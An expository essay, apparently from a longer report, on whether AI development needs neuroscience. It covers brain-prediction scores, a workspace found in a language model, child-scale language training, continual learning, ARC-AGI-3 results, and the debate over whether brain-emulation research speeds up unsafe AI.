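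Zador and colleagues' 2022 case for future borrowing relies on different abilities, perception and the control of movement. They proposed an "embodied Turing test", which an artificial animal passes if an observer cannot tell its behavior from the real animal's. An artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam. They argued that once a machine had an animal's abilities, the remaining step to human intelligence would be much smaller, because abstract thought evolved recently and built on those older skills. Developers have so far made most of their progress in the opposite order. By 2026 language models could pass professional examinations, while *NeuroAI and Beyond* reported that no system could make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen. Brain research could still help with robots, but this order of progress counts against the idea that AI must acquire an animal's skills first.

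### Networks that predict brain activity

Gershman recommends looking for convergence instead of inspiration. If engineers invent an algorithm and neuroscientists later find it in the brain, that suggests the engineers are on the right track, at least for building human-like intelligence.

The best-known evidence of this kind began with Daniel Yamins and colleagues in 2014. According to *STSBench*, a dataset for modelling the visual cortex, they found that convolutional networks trained to recognise objects were highly predictive of activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. Later studies found that the networks' early layers best predict early visual areas and their later layers later ones, even though nobody had trained the networks to match these areas.

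In a typical experiment, researchers show pictures to a monkey and record from electrodes in its visual cortex. They run the same pictures through a network and fit a weighted sum of the activities in one of its layers to predict each electrode's response. Then they test the predictions on pictures they had held back. In one such test, *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* reports that the best layer's predictions, after correction for noise, had a correlation of 0.95 with responses in V4, an intermediate visual area, and 0.88 with those in the inferior temporal cortex. Squaring 0.88 shows that the predictions accounted for about 77% of the variation that a model could explain in the inferior temporal cortex.

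The correction matters because a neuron's response to the same picture varies a little from one viewing to the next. If 40% of the variation in its responses is noise, no model can predict more than 60%, so a model that predicts 57% scores 95%.

Martin Schrimpf and colleagues extended the method to language in 2021. They compared many language models with brain recordings from people reading or listening, and found that the best transformers predicted nearly 100% of the explainable variation in some datasets. Models that predicted the next word better also tended to fit the recordings better. *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (2022) takes such similarities as a sign that the brain, too, processes language partly by prediction.

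A high score does not establish this, because the linear formula can hide large differences. Suppose a neuron's response is 3a + b, where a and b are two features of a picture. One network has one unit for a and one for b. A second network has units for p = a + b and q = a − b. Both predict the neuron's response perfectly, since 2p + q is also 3a + b. The score does not show which set of features the brain uses, or how either network computed its features.

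This problem arises in real data. In *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations* (2023), St-Yves, Allen and colleagues trained networks directly on brain scans instead of on object recognition. One network predicted activity in four visual areas through a single chain of layers, while another had a separate branch for each area. The branched network predicted the activity accurately without forming the hierarchy that researchers thought the earlier results supported. For language, *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* (2024) offers another explanation of the fit. Predicting words may be a good way to discover features of language useful for many purposes, including whatever the brain does with them. Gershman adds that in early visual areas even sophisticated models do only slightly better than untrained ones.

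In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter standard. A model would have to match an animal's behaviour, and its internal activity would have to match a brain's at least as closely as one individual's brain activity matches another's. That would rule out many weak matches, though a model could still pass while using different mechanisms from the brain.

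### A workspace inside a language model

In July 2026 researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported a different kind of resemblance. They looked inside a language model for a structure that neuroscientists had proposed for the brain. According to global workspace theory, most of the brain's processing is automatic and inaccessible, but a small part enters a shared workspace. A person can talk about what is in the workspace, reason with it and use it for many tasks.

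Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, searched for a global workspace with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output changes when each internal value changes slightly. By averaging these effects over many contexts, the lens finds the concepts that a model is "poised to verbalize", as MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) puts it. The resulting set of representations, called the J-space, lies in a band of the model's middle layers. According to Goltsev's summary in *The Model's Inner Stage* (2026), when the J-space was removed, the model could still write fluent text but lost its ability to reason flexibly.

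The removal result is better evidence than the model's ability to report what is in the J-space, since the lens selects representations by their effect on what the model later writes. The theory also guided the search. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, mention in their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the Anthropic report was still changing during their discussions with Lindsey, partly in response to their questions. This probably improved the report, but it makes their commentary less independent than an outside review.

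Similar functions can also have different mechanisms. The Transmitter notes that workspace theories seem to assume activity that flows continuously through time, as it does in the brain but not in a transformer. Still, nobody designed the J-space, and it appeared in a model that learned from text. If the finding holds up, it is a case of convergence and weakens the argument that developers need to copy a structure from the brain to get its function.

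### Training large models on brain recordings

Neuroscientists have begun to adopt the scaling methods that overtook brain research as a route to human-level AI. The Transmitter's *Accepting “the bitter lesson” and embracing the brain’s complexity* argues that models fitted to one controlled experiment rarely generalise, because the brain's activity depends on too many things to control. The article calls for large networks trained on recordings from many animals, brain regions and tasks. It says this would require shared archives, professional engineers, and more computing than any single laboratory can afford.

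Two projects that simulate the brain, rather than emulate it, show what such models can do. In 2025 researchers from MICrONS, the project that mapped the cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, trained a network on the brain activity of several mice as they watched videos. After a little extra training, the network could predict a new mouse's responses, including those to kinds of pictures it had not been trained on. It also helped to predict the anatomical types of cells. Meta's TRIBE v2, released in 2026, predicts a person's brain scans from the video, sound and language they take in.

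It is unclear whether large neural networks help anyone understand the brain. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* contrasts them with Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's equations for the nerve impulse, which predict its shape and explain it with four variables. A large network may predict better without explaining anything. The essay describes an experiment in which Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on tens of millions of simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions very accurately, but when the researchers trained it further to infer the force of gravity, its answers implied different laws for different sets of data. It had learned a collection of rules that worked for the orbits it was trained on instead of the single law that produced them.

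Accurate predictions may be enough for some purposes. If they lead to a drug or a way to stop seizures, the essay concedes, the public will probably not mind the lack of an explanation. An engineer who hopes to build AI from the brain also needs to understand how the brain works, and a network that imitates a brain region is as hard to interpret as the region itself. The Transmitter's earlier essay makes a similar point about connectomes by noting that ChatGPT's developers know every connection in it and still do not understand how it works. Networks trained on recordings might supply the models of brain regions that Kurzweil wanted without making the regions' principles any easier to find.

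## Learning from little data and learning continually

People still do two things that trained networks do badly or not at all. A child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the language used to train a model, so the child has much higher sample efficiency, meaning more improvement per unit of data or experience. People also keep gaining lasting knowledge and skills without losing most of what they already knew, which AI researchers call continual learning. Those who think AI still needs the brain's algorithms rely heavily on these two gaps.

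### How many words a child hears

The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, started from estimates that children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year. By the age of 12 that comes to between 24 and 84 million. Ganguli uses a round figure of 100 million words for a person and ten trillion for a modern language model, so the ratio is

10^13 ÷ 10^8 = 100,000

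By the organisers' estimates, the ratio for a 12-year-old is between about 120,000 and 420,000. Ganguli says a person would need 240,000 years to read what a model reads, which implies a reading pace of about 114,000 words a day.

These figures count only words, and LeCun has argued that including what children see reverses the comparison. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 20 million bytes a second, for a total of about 10^15 bytes. Ten trillion words, at six bytes each, come to about a twentieth of that. But most of what reaches the eye repeats what reached it a moment earlier, and children born blind still learn to speak fluently. Ganguli also doubts that seeing more scenes and objects could explain how people got from Newton to quantum mechanics in about ten generations.

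He finds a better explanation in how children learn. A child would learn little if someone read out random sentences from the internet and revealed the next word each time, yet developers carry out the first stage of a model's training in roughly this way. Parents and teachers put lessons in a sensible order, and children run small experiments and choose what to look at next. Part of the gap between children and models may therefore come from how they are taught.

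Evolution also helps children learn from less data by giving them good built-in assumptions. In the interview with Patel, Marblestone mentioned a project based on the neuroscientist Doris Tsao's ideas, which aims to build vision systems that need less training because they assume from the start that objects have surfaces and can hide one another. But evolution can't have supplied any English vocabulary, and the genome, by Kurzweil's estimate, could hold the equivalent of only a few million words. Evolution probably helped children more by improving how they learn than by supplying extra data.

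A model also learns far more facts than any child, and it uses much of the ten trillion words to do so. Few 12-year-olds can explain a tax treaty or translate Portuguese into Korean. Once trained, a model can also pick up some things as quickly as a person. If a user writes that "to florp" means to fold a letter in thirds, the model can use the verb correctly in its next sentence. The 100,000-fold ratio measures the data used in the original training, so it is a poor guide to how many examples a trained model needs to learn something new.

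### Training models on a child's share of words

The BabyLM competition tests how much of the ratio is necessary. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), it began in 2023 and has two main tracks, one for models trained on fewer than 100 million words and one for models trained on fewer than 10 million. A child takes between 18 months and five years to hear 10 million words. The training text only partly resembles what a child hears. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) reports that only 39% of the text in the competition's first year was "developmentally plausible", and the rest came from high-quality sources such as Wikipedia.

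BLiMP, one of the main tests, uses pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the keys are here" and "the keys is here". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. In the first year, the organisers reported that the best entry did better overall than models trained on trillions of words. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, got more than 80% of the BLiMP pairs right even when trained on 10 million words. It scored below 60% with either amount of training text on EWoK, which also uses paired choices but tests basic knowledge about the physical and social world.

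The number of words a child encounters is therefore enough to teach a network most of the grammar that BLiMP covers, but so far it has not been enough to teach common sense. In the 2024 track for images and text, no entry beat the organisers' baseline models. The organisers also found that entries that used more computing tended to score higher. Some of these had trained on the same text many times, and from 2025 the rules allowed at most ten passes.

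GPT-BERT's designers combined two standard kinds of language model by training it both to predict the next word and to fill in words hidden elsewhere in a sentence. Marblestone told Patel that the brain might do something related. He said any area of the cortex might be able to predict any part of its input from any other part, whereas a language model predicts only what comes next. When Patel asked why developers couldn't train networks to do the same, Marblestone answered that this might be the way. GPT-BERT is a small step in that direction.

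*Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) objects to treating such models as evidence about people. With so little data, a model's behaviour depends mostly on its inductive bias, the assumptions built into its architecture, training method and starting weights. Unless someone shows that children share those assumptions, a good score doesn't show that children learn the same way. This is a serious problem for psychologists but not for engineers, who want to know whether better assumptions can replace data.

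The competition is now spreading beyond English. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a track covering English, Dutch and Chinese, and *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) describes a separate contest for Chinese. Grammar tests in all these languages would still leave most of a 12-year-old's abilities untested.

### Why models stop learning after training

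Developers normally freeze a model's weights before they release it. This lets them test one version thoroughly and run the same version for everyone, and it prevents hostile users from training the model to behave badly. But even a developer who wanted a model to keep learning would face catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to forget old tasks when they learn new ones.

A network with two weights is enough to show how this happens. It computes

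output = w₁ × a + w₂ × b

and both weights are 0.5. It has already learned that when a and b are both 1, the output should be 1. Now someone trains it on a new example, in which a is 1, b is 0 and the output should be 0. Because b is 0, changing w₂ would make no difference, so gradient descent leaves it alone and moves w₁ to 0. The network gets the new example right, but its answer to the old one has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

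The network could have fit both examples, since weights of 0 and 1 satisfy them. Training would have reached those weights if the trainer had kept mixing in the old example. Developers can also mix old material into a large model's training, but they have to keep doing so to preserve what it has learned, and they cannot easily tell which material preserves which ability.

Most products avoid the problem by storing new information outside the weights:

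| Method | Where new information goes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Long context | Into the prompt, the text a model processes before it answers | Long prompts are expensive, and the information is lost when the conversation ends |
| Retrieval | Into a searchable store, from which software copies passages into the prompt | The search may miss the right passage |
| External memory | Into notes that the model writes for later use | The model has to judge in advance what it will need |
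| Weight updates | Into the model itself | New training can damage old abilities |

If a company's AI assistant needs to know that invoices go out on the 15th, a note is enough. The skill of reading images from a new kind of medical scanner is much harder to put in a note, because it consists of thousands of small adjustments that a radiologist could not write down. Weight updates are the natural way to store a skill like this.

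Two teams made progress on weight updates in 2025. Jessy Lin and colleagues, mostly at Meta, taught a model new facts and measured how far its score on other questions fell. Ordinary training cut the score by 89%. LoRA, a common method that trains only a small set of added weights and needs fewer computing resources, cut it by 71%. Their own method changed only the few memory slots most specific to the new facts. It taught the model just as much and cut the score by 11%. But if every batch of facts cut the remaining score by 11%, only about 31% of the original score would be left after ten batches.

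Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT had a model turn each new passage into training material for itself, and rewarded it when the material helped it answer questions about the passage. After training on this material, the model answered 47.0% of the questions correctly without seeing the passage, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. When the researchers trained it on one passage after another, it still forgot earlier ones.

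Weight updates have also helped with abstract puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) recounts the history of its ARC-AGI tests, in which the solver gets a handful of examples and must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. In 2024, entrants reached 53.5% on the first version with test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights on a puzzle's own examples before it answers. In 2025, a team from Nvidia won the contest on the harder second version with 24%, using test-time training on a fairly small model along with artificial practice puzzles. These systems learn quickly from a few examples, but they don't have to keep what they learn, so they can avoid the hardest part of continual learning.

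### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026 and replaced the earlier versions' puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. Nobody explains the rules or even the goal. The designers left out letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go", so a player can rely only on basic ideas, for example that objects persist and bounce.

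In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation hoped the test would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI systems learn. It scores each completed level by

level score = (human's actions ÷ AI's actions)²

with the ratio limited to 1.15. If a typical successful human needs 10 actions and a model needs 20, the model scores 25%. If it needs 100, it scores 1%. To save money, the testers stop a model once it has used five times the human number, at which point finishing the level would earn it only 4%. A very low total can therefore come from slow success as well as from failure.

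The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average tester would have scored 48% on the easier public games.

AI systems did far worse at first. In the foundation's table of release scores, as revised in April, the best was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and determines what it can see from one turn to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for several levels of reasoning effort, including these:

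| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves Astra's private reasoning between moves and uses compaction, which condenses a long history so the model can keep using it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort.

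OpenAI had explained the difference in July, after an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8%. The official harness threw away the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Each picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the model could see at most about 42 past pictures. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI stood to benefit from that result, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra later showed the same kind of effect.

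The adapter let Astra remember its own guesses. It did not give Astra a better learning algorithm, since the weights were the same in both tests. The Standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies, and the like-for-like rise since March is from 0.50% to 62.7%. The adapter seems closer to the human test, which makes it more suitable for comparing Astra with people. The human testers had no notepad, but they could remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

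With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage in efficiency even after AI systems could finish the games. Astra's result is strong evidence that a trained network can learn the rules of a small new world from very little experience. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 100% for GPT-6.2 and 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, though the *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that such scores may come from either harness.

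Some of Astra's efficiency may come from practice before the test. The foundation suspects that developers had trained models on huge numbers of puzzles like those in its first two tests, because Gemini 3 used the tests' colour code in its reasoning without having been given it. To make such practice harder, the foundation kept 110 games private and designed them to be unlike the 25 public ones. A developer could still generate many small games and train a model on them, though people also come to the test with experience of games.

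Astra also tracked the games in its own compact shorthand, recording objects, rules and the order of its planned moves. Marcus (2026), who had argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world, felt vindicated, but wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that it is unknown how robust the ability is. Early symbolic researchers wrote such symbols by hand, but nobody had to do that for Astra or find out how a brain represents a game.

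The games are closed and predictable, and each has one fixed goal. Astra can win them without changing its weights, so the result doesn't show whether it could build up a skill over months of work. The 99.9% run also cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while the human testers cost about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### What the brain's example proves

The brain shows that a physical system can learn from little data and never stop learning, but it doesn't show that only the brain's method can do this. The usual argument from these gaps, that AI therefore needs the brain's method, doesn't follow. More data can also make up for low sample efficiency without any study of the brain, and developers of language models have mostly taken this approach, using enormous amounts of text.

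That approach works only where there is plenty of existing knowledge to carry over. Few people have written down how a particular factory runs or how a laboratory's new technique fails, and a system meant to do the full range of human work would have to learn such things on the job. The gap therefore matters, but engineers may close it by other means, as they did for the games in ARC-AGI-3 by giving the model a better memory of its own reasoning.

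The argument can also be wrong about why humans learn quickly. If children do so mainly because they choose their own experiments and adults teach them well, developers should study teaching before the brain. Ganguli wants AI to borrow active learning, a planned order of lessons and learning from others, all of which psychologists can observe without examining the brain. He also thinks AI may need something like the brain's division into parts with different learning rules, which would require neuroscience, but he does not want engineers to limit themselves to evolution's designs.

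The longer engineers fail, the more persuasive the brain's example becomes, because it is the only working system left to study. But researchers still have to find out how it works. Marblestone told Patel that this might be the most important question in science and that he did not know the answer. His main proposal was to give neuroscientists much better tools.

Some possible results would favour ordinary engineering. One would be a network that used methods its designers found by trial and error to learn a 12-year-old's general knowledge, as well as grammar, from only as many words and pictures as a 12-year-old has encountered. Another would be a model that updated its own weights while working in one job for a year, without getting worse at anything it could do at the start.

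Researchers could provide evidence for neuroscience by finding a mechanism in the brain that engineers had not already invented, building it into a network, and showing that the network then needed, say, a tenth of the data for the same ability. They would have to compare it with a conventional network given as much computing and tuning, and show that the advantage disappeared when they removed the mechanism. The case for studying the brain would be very strong if conventional networks had meanwhile failed for years to match that reduction in data.

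## Whether brain research speeds up unsafe AI

If neuroscientists found a mechanism that cut a network's need for data to a tenth, AI developers would probably adopt it at once, whether or not anyone knew how to make the resulting systems safe. This risk was a serious objection to whole brain emulation among people who otherwise thought it the safer route. Long before a team could copy a whole brain, it would know a good deal about how parts of one work, and others could use that knowledge to build neuromorphic AI, which borrows from the brain without fully copying it. Scaling has made the worry less urgent, partly because the AI that arrived instead already has one of the faults people feared in neuromorphic AI.

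### Technology coupling

Bostrom used the term "technology coupling" for cases in which promoting one technology also brings about another, possibly unwanted technology. His example was emulation and neuromorphic AI, according to *Superintelligence 27*. In an article for The Conversation, he wrote that efforts at emulation "would probably spill over into neuromorphic AI" even before they produced a crude, distorted copy of a person.

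He expected this because neuromorphic AI requires less knowledge of the brain than emulation, which has to get every important part right. Programmers already had some of the brain's principles, such as learning from reward, and perhaps needed only a few more. They could fill in the rest with ordinary software.

LessWrong's definition of neuromorphic AI gives the usual reason for ranking it as the least safe kind of AI: it has neither an emulation's faithful copy of human values nor the theoretical guarantees that a cleaner design might allow. This would be the result if a team copied how the cortex learns but not the circuits behind compassion.

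Bostrom compared people who build AI by copying the brain to a student who passes an exam by copying a classmate's answers. He preferred AI designed from mathematical first principles, because its programmers would be more likely to understand what they were doing. He also disliked "brute force" methods, which use huge amounts of computing to make up for missing insight, because they too could succeed without much understanding.

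### How likely spillover has to be

The earlier comparison of two transitions used invented risks of catastrophe of 0.24 if emulation comes first and 0.30 if developers build AI directly. It left out spillover. Let q be the probability that emulation research produces neuromorphic AI before it produces an emulation, and suppose that neuromorphic AI carries a risk of 0.40. The total risk from pursuing emulation is then

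q × 0.40 + (1 − q) × 0.24

This total is lower than 0.30 only if q is below (0.30 − 0.24) ÷ (0.40 − 0.24) = 0.375. With q at 0.2 the total is 0.272, and with q at 0.5 it is 0.32. So a person could think emulation much safer than AI and still oppose research on it, if they thought q, the chance of spillover, was above 0.375.

The formula assumes that the research determines what arrives first. Suppose instead that ordinary AI arrives first in 90% of cases whatever brain researchers do, neuromorphic AI in 8% and an emulation in 2%. The total risk is then 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.08 × 0.40 + 0.02 × 0.24, or about 0.307. On balance, the research still raises the risk, but only slightly.

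### Eth's proposed remedy

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, agreed with Bostrom that neuromorphic AI was the most dangerous kind, and looked for research that would help emulation more. He compared three routes, using "de novo" for AI that programmers build from the ground up:

| Route | Main requirements | Safety, in Eth's view |
|---|---|---|
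| De novo AI | Computing hardware and AI research | Intermediate, because people could align it more easily than a messy design |
| Neuromorphic AI | Hardware and neuroscience, especially its concepts | Lowest, because it is messy and lacks human safeguards |
| Whole brain emulation | More hardware, detailed neuroscience and nanoscale neural probes | Highest, because an accurate copy has human values |

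Eth suggested that safety first falls and then rises steeply as AI becomes more similar to the human brain, a pattern he called a J-curve. He based the curve on these arguments, not on data.

Eth's remedy was to speed up work on nanoscale neural probes, which nobody had yet built. Large numbers of them would record activity inside a living brain at a resolution finer than a single cell. Eth thought emulation would need them because much of the brain's processing takes place within synapses and the branches of neurons, while builders of neuromorphic AI could often manage without such detail. Sandberg and Bostrom had thought scans of dead tissue, combined with laboratory experiments on neurons, could be enough for an emulation. If they were right, the probes would do less to favour emulation over neuromorphic AI.

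The probes would also help neuromorphic AI overtake de novo AI. Eth replied that speeding up a technology by a few years matters most in a close race, and that emulation and neuromorphic AI would probably arrive close together because they rely on similar knowledge. For example, neuromorphic AI might otherwise arrive in 2050, emulation in 2053 and de novo AI in 2080. If the probes brought neuromorphic AI forward by five years and emulation by ten, emulation would arrive first, in 2043, two years before neuromorphic AI. If de novo AI were instead due in 2030, it would come first with or without the probes.

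The probes would do harm if neuromorphic AI was just behind de novo AI and emulation was far behind both. Eth recognised this danger and supported speeding up emulation only if neuromorphic AI did not become more likely to come first. He preferred this to slowing neuroscience, partly because a call for restraint might persuade only the most careful researchers to stop.

### The case against partial brain emulations

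The AI safety researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen makes a broader objection in *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, which he also posted on the Effective Altruism Forum after the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues. He worries that partial brain emulations would bring dangerous AI of any kind sooner, whereas Bostrom and Eth worried mainly about getting the wrong kind of AI.

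He would welcome a true human emulation, despite its risks, because it might help humanity survive the arrival of AI, but he objects to the work that has to come before it. He thinks that solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problem would be quite bad, and that a project that makes progress is much more likely to end up in that range than to finish. He would count a very accurate long-term model of a single neuron as a partial emulation, even though it couldn't think or talk, if it captured something that helps make brains powerful.

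A team that wants to emulate a human brain might sensibly start with a mouse. The mouse emulation may be harmless, but Benson-Tilsen points out that other people could take it, or rebuild it with the same methods, then enlarge its cortex and train the result. This could happen while the original team was still years away from emulating a human.

Benson-Tilsen considers several ways to avoid this and finds none convincing. A secret project would have to prevent leaks from a very large, long effort. A team might try to copy the brain without understanding it, but it would need models of small parts to test its methods, and a tool that can copy a whole brain can also copy a piece of cortex. Leaving out the slow chemical changes behind learning would keep AI developers from getting the learning algorithm. The copy might behave like a person for 30 seconds, but it could not form new concepts or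 long-term memories, and he doubts that it would be much more useful than a language model.

Machine learning could also be used to fill in whatever the scans miss. He thinks this would undermine the reason for copying a person. It is easier to train a system to be useful than to make it work the way a human does, so the additions would probably make the copy more capable without making it more human. The copy might start out close to the original person and gradually become something else as its artificial learning rules changed it.

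Some existing companies would want the results. Benson-Tilsen cites Flourish, which he says has $500 million in funding. One of its neuroscientists wants data "to support the discovery of the core algorithm" of the brain.

AI developers have taken little from neuroscience recently, but Benson-Tilsen doesn't think this counts against his argument. He says this is because neuroscience has not got very far, and he expects dangerous spillover only from a project that gets much closer to a working emulation. This is reasonable, but it makes his argument hard to test before the danger arrives. He also acknowledges that he is not an expert in neuroscience and formed most of these opinions recently.

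One commenter objected that a leak would hardly matter because AI companies are improving their systems without any help from brain research. Benson-Tilsen answered that the plan to use emulations makes sense only if a human brain can do something important that AI still cannot. A successful project would therefore put a new ability into a computer, and others could use it. This is a good answer to people who want emulations for their intelligence, but it works less well against those who want them mainly for their human values, since an emulation could be valuable for its trustworthiness even if AI already matched its abilities.

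### Whether brain maps help safety more than AI

Byrnes agrees that a project aimed at whole brain emulation would probably do harm, but he does not think this of all the research that might contribute to one. *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (Byrnes, 2023) defends connectomics, the work of mapping connectomes. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) His defence relies on his division of the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem.

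A map of the cortex shows the connections an animal has after learning. Like the weights of a trained network, these connections reveal little about the learning rule that produced them. Neuroscientists have also studied the cortex for decades, so he expects another map to add little to what AI developers could already find out.

The steering subsystem is different because it consists of a few thousand groups of neurons that do particular jobs, such as tracking loneliness. In the discussion of Benson-Tilsen's post, Byrnes estimates that researchers carefully characterise about ten of these groups a year. At that rate, finishing would take centuries. A connectome would not explain the groups by itself, but it would help researchers choose which to study. Developers can probably build a very capable AI without knowing how human compassion works, so they have little reason to find out, and the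 research will not happen in time unless someone pushes for it.

Byrnes saw a possible benefit for emulation too. Anyone who understands a brain well enough to emulate it also understands it well enough to build brain-like AI. The AI would normally come first because it doesn't require scanning a person. If a complete human connectome already existed when researchers understood the brain that well, the two might be completed at almost the same time. But Byrnes gave reasons why emulation might still take years longer. For example, a developer of brain-like AI could use artificial parts wherever knowledge of the brain was missing.

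In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne propose a five-year, $150 million project to carry out Marblestone's idea of comparing mammals' steering circuits. It would map the brains of species including mice, monogamous prairie voles and naked mole-rats, which live in cooperative colonies. Besides help with alignment, they promise lessons for energy-efficient neuromorphic chips and graduates trained in "brain-inspired AI engineering". A funder who shares Benson-Tilsen's worry could reasonably count the training of those graduates against the project.

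Benson-Tilsen is less sure about connectomics than about emulation. He distrusts anyone who offers a lot of progress on alignment in exchange for a little progress towards dangerous AI, because earlier offers like this turned out badly and funders did not foresee it. Byrnes thinks this is a reason to examine each proposal sceptically, but not to reject it in advance. Byrnes has the better argument about connectomics because he explains why a brain map should help one kind of research more than the other. However, his argument depends on his theory that the cortex learns from scratch, which neuroscientists have not confirmed.

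### The estimate of one day

A 2026 memo on LessWrong, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, tries to measure the effect. Its author wrote it with help from Claude, Anthropic's language model, and describes the appendices, including this estimate, as mostly Claude's writing. The appendix estimates how much sooner AI would arrive if someone spent $100 million on emulation research:

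acceleration in years = neuroscience's share of AI progress × ($100 million ÷ yearly spending on relevant neuroscience)

The central estimates are 3% for neuroscience's share and 7% for the spending ratio. Their product is 0.21% of a year, or about 0.8 days, with low and high estimates of 0.2 and 4 days. The length of the wait for AI cancels out, because a longer wait gives neuroscience more progress to contribute to but makes $100 million a smaller part of total spending.

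The 3% share comes from a rough reading of history. The memo lists major innovations in deep learning and finds that neuroscience strongly influenced very few of them, and almost none in recent years. The author thinks the most likely value is zero. The high estimate of 10% allows for a 20% chance each decade of a breakthrough that brings AI five years closer.

An average speedup of a few days can reflect a small chance of a much larger one. If relevant neuroscience spending stays constant, $100 million is about 0.7% of a decade's total at the memo's central ratio. Multiplying that by the 20% chance of a breakthrough gives about a 1 in 700 chance that this money brings AI five years closer. The average speedup is 2.6 days, but someone who fears that losing five years of safety work could be disastrous may care more about the 1 in 700 chance than the average.

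The estimate also assumes that future emulation research will contribute about as much to AI as past neuroscience did, whereas Benson-Tilsen is concerned with a project that gets much further than any has so far. Both could be right, because a typical emulation grant might make almost no difference to AI, while a project that nearly succeeded could make a large one.

### What scaling did to the worry

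Developers built today's most capable AI without first finding the brain's algorithms, so a leak from emulation research is no longer the obvious way for powerful AI to arrive early. Eth counted machine learning as a route to de novo AI, but trained networks are hard to understand and lack the clean design Bostrom hoped for. Marblestone and Payne call our understanding of why frontier AI systems choose one action over another "remarkably hazy". Scaling looks most like Bostrom's brute-force path, which he grouped with neuromorphic AI because its builders might not understand what they had made.

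This makes neuromorphic AI look less bad by comparison. If the risk from building AI directly is 0.38 instead of 0.30, and the other invented figures stay the same, emulation research lowers the total risk as long as q is below 0.875. That would be a strong argument for the research if an emulation could still arrive first, but scaling has been so fast that this is now much less likely. The change therefore matters little in practice unless something delays ordinary AI.

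The worry would become urgent again if trained networks stopped improving short of human level and turned out to need the cortex's way of learning to go further. A discovery about the cortex could then determine when human-level AI arrived. Developers would already have enormous data centres to try it in, so the world might have less time to prepare than if the same discovery had come in 2014.

If governments agreed to pause AI development, research into the brain's learning algorithms could continue and produce the kind of advance the pause was meant to prevent. Officials could look for very large training runs, but Benson-Tilsen points out that theoretical work and small experiments are much harder to track. Byrnes doubts that regulators could recognise such work from its stated purpose. He says almost everyone he can think of who is trying to develop a more powerful successor to language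 models already presents the work as good for safety, and that most of them sincerely believe it.

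## Whether human brain emulation can arrive in time to matter

Human brain emulation could help people through the arrival of human-level AI only if it came before or very soon after. As of 2026, nobody has emulated even the roundworm, although biologists published the wiring of its roughly 300 neurons in 1986. AI has made brain maps much cheaper to produce, but researchers still know too little about how to turn a map into a working brain. The memo that estimated the speedup from emulation research at about a day also concludes that a human emulation is unlikely before human-level AI and would probably come a year or more after it. Claude wrote most of the memo's appendices, so its figures need checking. Several are too optimistic about emulation, but the conclusion holds up.

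### From the worm to the human brain

Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed progress on five species in autumn 2025:

| Species | Neurons | Recorded at once, cell by cell | Wiring mapped | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | About half | About ten complete maps | Zigzag crawling towards a chemical |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | About 80%, once a second | Whole brain imaged, with checks still under way | Swimming to hold position in a current |
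| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | The upper part of the brain | Complete | Feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 1 million, twice a second | 0.2% | Activity in parts of the visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | About 100 with one probe | Less than 0.0001% | Average activity seen in brain scans |

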